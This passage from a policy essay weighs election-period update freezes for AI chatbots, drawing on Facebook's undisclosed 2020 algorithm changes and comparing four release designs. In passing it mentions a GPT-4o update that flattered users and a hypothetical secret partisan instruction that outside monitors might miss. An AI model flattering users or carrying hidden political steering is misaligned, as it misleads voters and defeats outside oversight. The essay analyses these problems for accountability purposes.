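A chatbot developer could not copy these systems unchanged. Kurup and colleagues found that code complexity predicted risk much better than the number of lines changed, but a short, simple edit to a system prompt can alter millions of answers. The developer would have to learn from its own past mistakes, which requires a record of what it changed and how the answers shifted. Until it has that record, it could decide which changes to hold back based on the part of the system they affect.

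### Facebook's emergency changes in 2020

Around the 2020 US election, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed ranking algorithm rather than freezing it. The changes made news from untrustworthy sources less visible while false claims of voter fraud were spreading. They seem to have worked, but they also complicated a major experiment.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied consenting Facebook and Instagram users. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual algorithm. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the newest posts first. Meta funded the research and supplied 12 of its authors, but had no right to approve the paper.

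The paper did not report the 63 changes, although they altered the control group's feed partway through the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used another Meta dataset to check how much this might matter. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between November 3, 2020, and March 8, 2021. Facebook went back to its earlier algorithm that March, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

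The lower level applied on 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and did not affect the newest-first feed, a rough calculation suggests that the usual algorithm would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than that feed, rather than the published 40.9%.

The true effect could be larger or smaller. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. Election misinformation may also have surged in November, in which case the changes had an effect larger than 24%.

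The original researchers replied that their results compared the newest-first feed with Facebook's algorithm at the time, and that readers should not apply them to other algorithms. They stood by their overall conclusions and pointed out that their paper had acknowledged a different algorithm might give different results. The editors of *Science*, which had published the experiment, still wrote in an editorial that the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

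Meta said that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had publicly announced the algorithm change but that the researchers had not discussed it much. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the original papers from Meta's collaborations with academics explicitly mentioned the changes. The paper's caveat does not answer this objection, because a general warning about other algorithms does not disclose that the algorithm changed during the experiment.

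A strict freeze would have prevented changes that probably protected voters. Recording the changes would have taken Facebook very little effort and would have let the researchers analyze the weeks before and after November 3 separately. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes were still not public.

### What campaigners have asked for

In two prominent sets of demands, US civil society groups call for faster action during elections, not a freeze. In July 2024, Harper recommended that AI developers prepare procedures to respond quickly to new falsehoods, and regularly update the keyword lists and classifiers that trigger warnings. Several other recommendations would make chatbots more predictable. Harper also asked developers to test answers to common election questions, date every change to their election policies, and avoid using a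 person's stored chats to shape political answers.

The other demands come from Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), an open letter of June 17 signed by 24 organizations, including the NAACP and Common Cause. The signatories wanted online platforms to follow "heightened intervention protocols" from 90 days before the general election until officials certify the results. For the midterms, this period began on August 5. A full freeze on the same dates would have prevented platforms from adjusting their systems in response to new problems.

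The letter also said that chatbots should not answer questions about when, where and how to vote, and should send people to official websites instead. This rule would provide much of the stability of a freeze for these questions, because users would get the same link before and after an update as long as the filter kept working. But some people won't follow the link, and they would go without an answer even when the chatbot would have given a correct one.

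### Fifty elections a year

Most of these proposals concern American elections, but people around the world use the same chatbots. Suppose fifty countries hold a national election in a year, with a 30-day freeze before each one. On an average day, about four freezes would be in force (50 × 30 ÷ 365). If the elections fell on random dates, the chance that a given day had no freeze would be (1 − 30/365)⁵⁰, or about 1.4%. A developer with one worldwide version of its model could update it on about five days a year.

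Real elections sometimes fall close together, which would leave more free days. But some years have many more elections. Harper counted over 80 countries with elections in 2024, which would leave less than half a day free in the whole year under the same assumptions. With 90-day freezes, even a year with fifty elections would have practically no free days.

The developer could instead freeze its chatbot only in the country that is about to vote. If new models come out at least 30 days apart, a 30-day freeze can include at most one launch, so the developer would have to run only two models, the latest and the one before it. OpenAI sometimes releases models faster than that, as it did in October 2026, but even three models would be manageable for a large company.

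Prompts, filters and search settings are harder to freeze by country because developers change them more often. Old copies take up little space, but each combination of an old prompt and a current filter could behave differently and would need testing. Identifying voters is also hard. An American soldier in Germany might get the German version, and a voter guide for Kenya might send its requests from a server in Ireland. A country can also have more than one election date. Under the voter-roll rule, an American state with a primary in early June and a general election in November has about 180 quiet days that year.

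Freezing only one layer of the system, the model's weights, is simpler. Developers already release weights as distinct snapshots, so a company could promise not to move a country's users to a different snapshot before an election. It could still correct prompts, filters and voting data. However, changes outside the weights, such as choosing different search sources, could also alter political answers a great deal.

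### Four designs compared

Developers can hold back releases. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause had nothing to do with elections, and Anthropic can decide when to end it. Still, the pause makes it harder for a leading developer to argue that competition rules out a delay of a few weeks.

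The table applies four designs to October 2026. Three of the changes are real, and the last is hypothetical.

| Design | Moving ChatGPT's users to GPT-6 | Adding Democracy Works data to ChatGPT | Correcting Google's answer about 2020 | Secretly adding a partisan instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | Barred | Barred | Barred without an exception | Barred |
| Freeze of weights only | Barred | Allowed | Allowed unless it needs retraining | Allowed |
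| Staged release with rollback | A few users first | A few users first | A few users first, which delays the fix | Caught only if someone tests for it |
| No freeze, same-day public log | Allowed and logged | Allowed and logged | Allowed and logged | A breach if the company leaves it out |

A **full freeze** is the easiest rule to state and the only one that directly bars all four changes. It would probably do more harm than good for a general chatbot, because it would keep known errors in place for everyone in order to avoid faults that might not occur. Exceptions would reduce the harm, but the developer would decide on its own requests, with no outside body like the EAC for voting machines. A freeze would not guarantee identical answers either, since machines can still fail and the web keeps changing.

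Freezing only the weights would delay the updates whose effects are hardest to predict, while still allowing other corrections. The harm would be modest if the freeze lasted a few weeks and covered one country at a time. Patients and other users there would have to wait for a better model, and the company would still need an exception to fix a dangerous fault in the old weights. The freeze would not address the hidden instruction unless the company also kept a public log.

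**Staged release** means giving an update to a small share of users first and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. This limits how many people encounter a fault, but only if the developer is checking for that fault. The GPT-4o update that flattered users passed such a trial. A developer could start in countries with no upcoming election to avoid testing the update on voters, but a trial in Denmark would not reveal that the model gives Arizona voters a wrong deadline. Staged release would also make it harder for outside testers to work out which version they were using.

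**Same-day public logging** lets developers correct errors at once and would have spared the Facebook researchers much of their trouble. It can't prevent a late fault, but it helps people find the cause sooner. On election day, same-day logging is too slow, because an entry that appears at 8 p.m. can't help an Arizonan whose polling place closed at 7. The software should publish each entry when the change goes live. A dishonest company could still leave out an entry. Outside monitors would be more likely to expose the omission if the weights were frozen, because they could already rule out a new model as the reason for a change in its answers.
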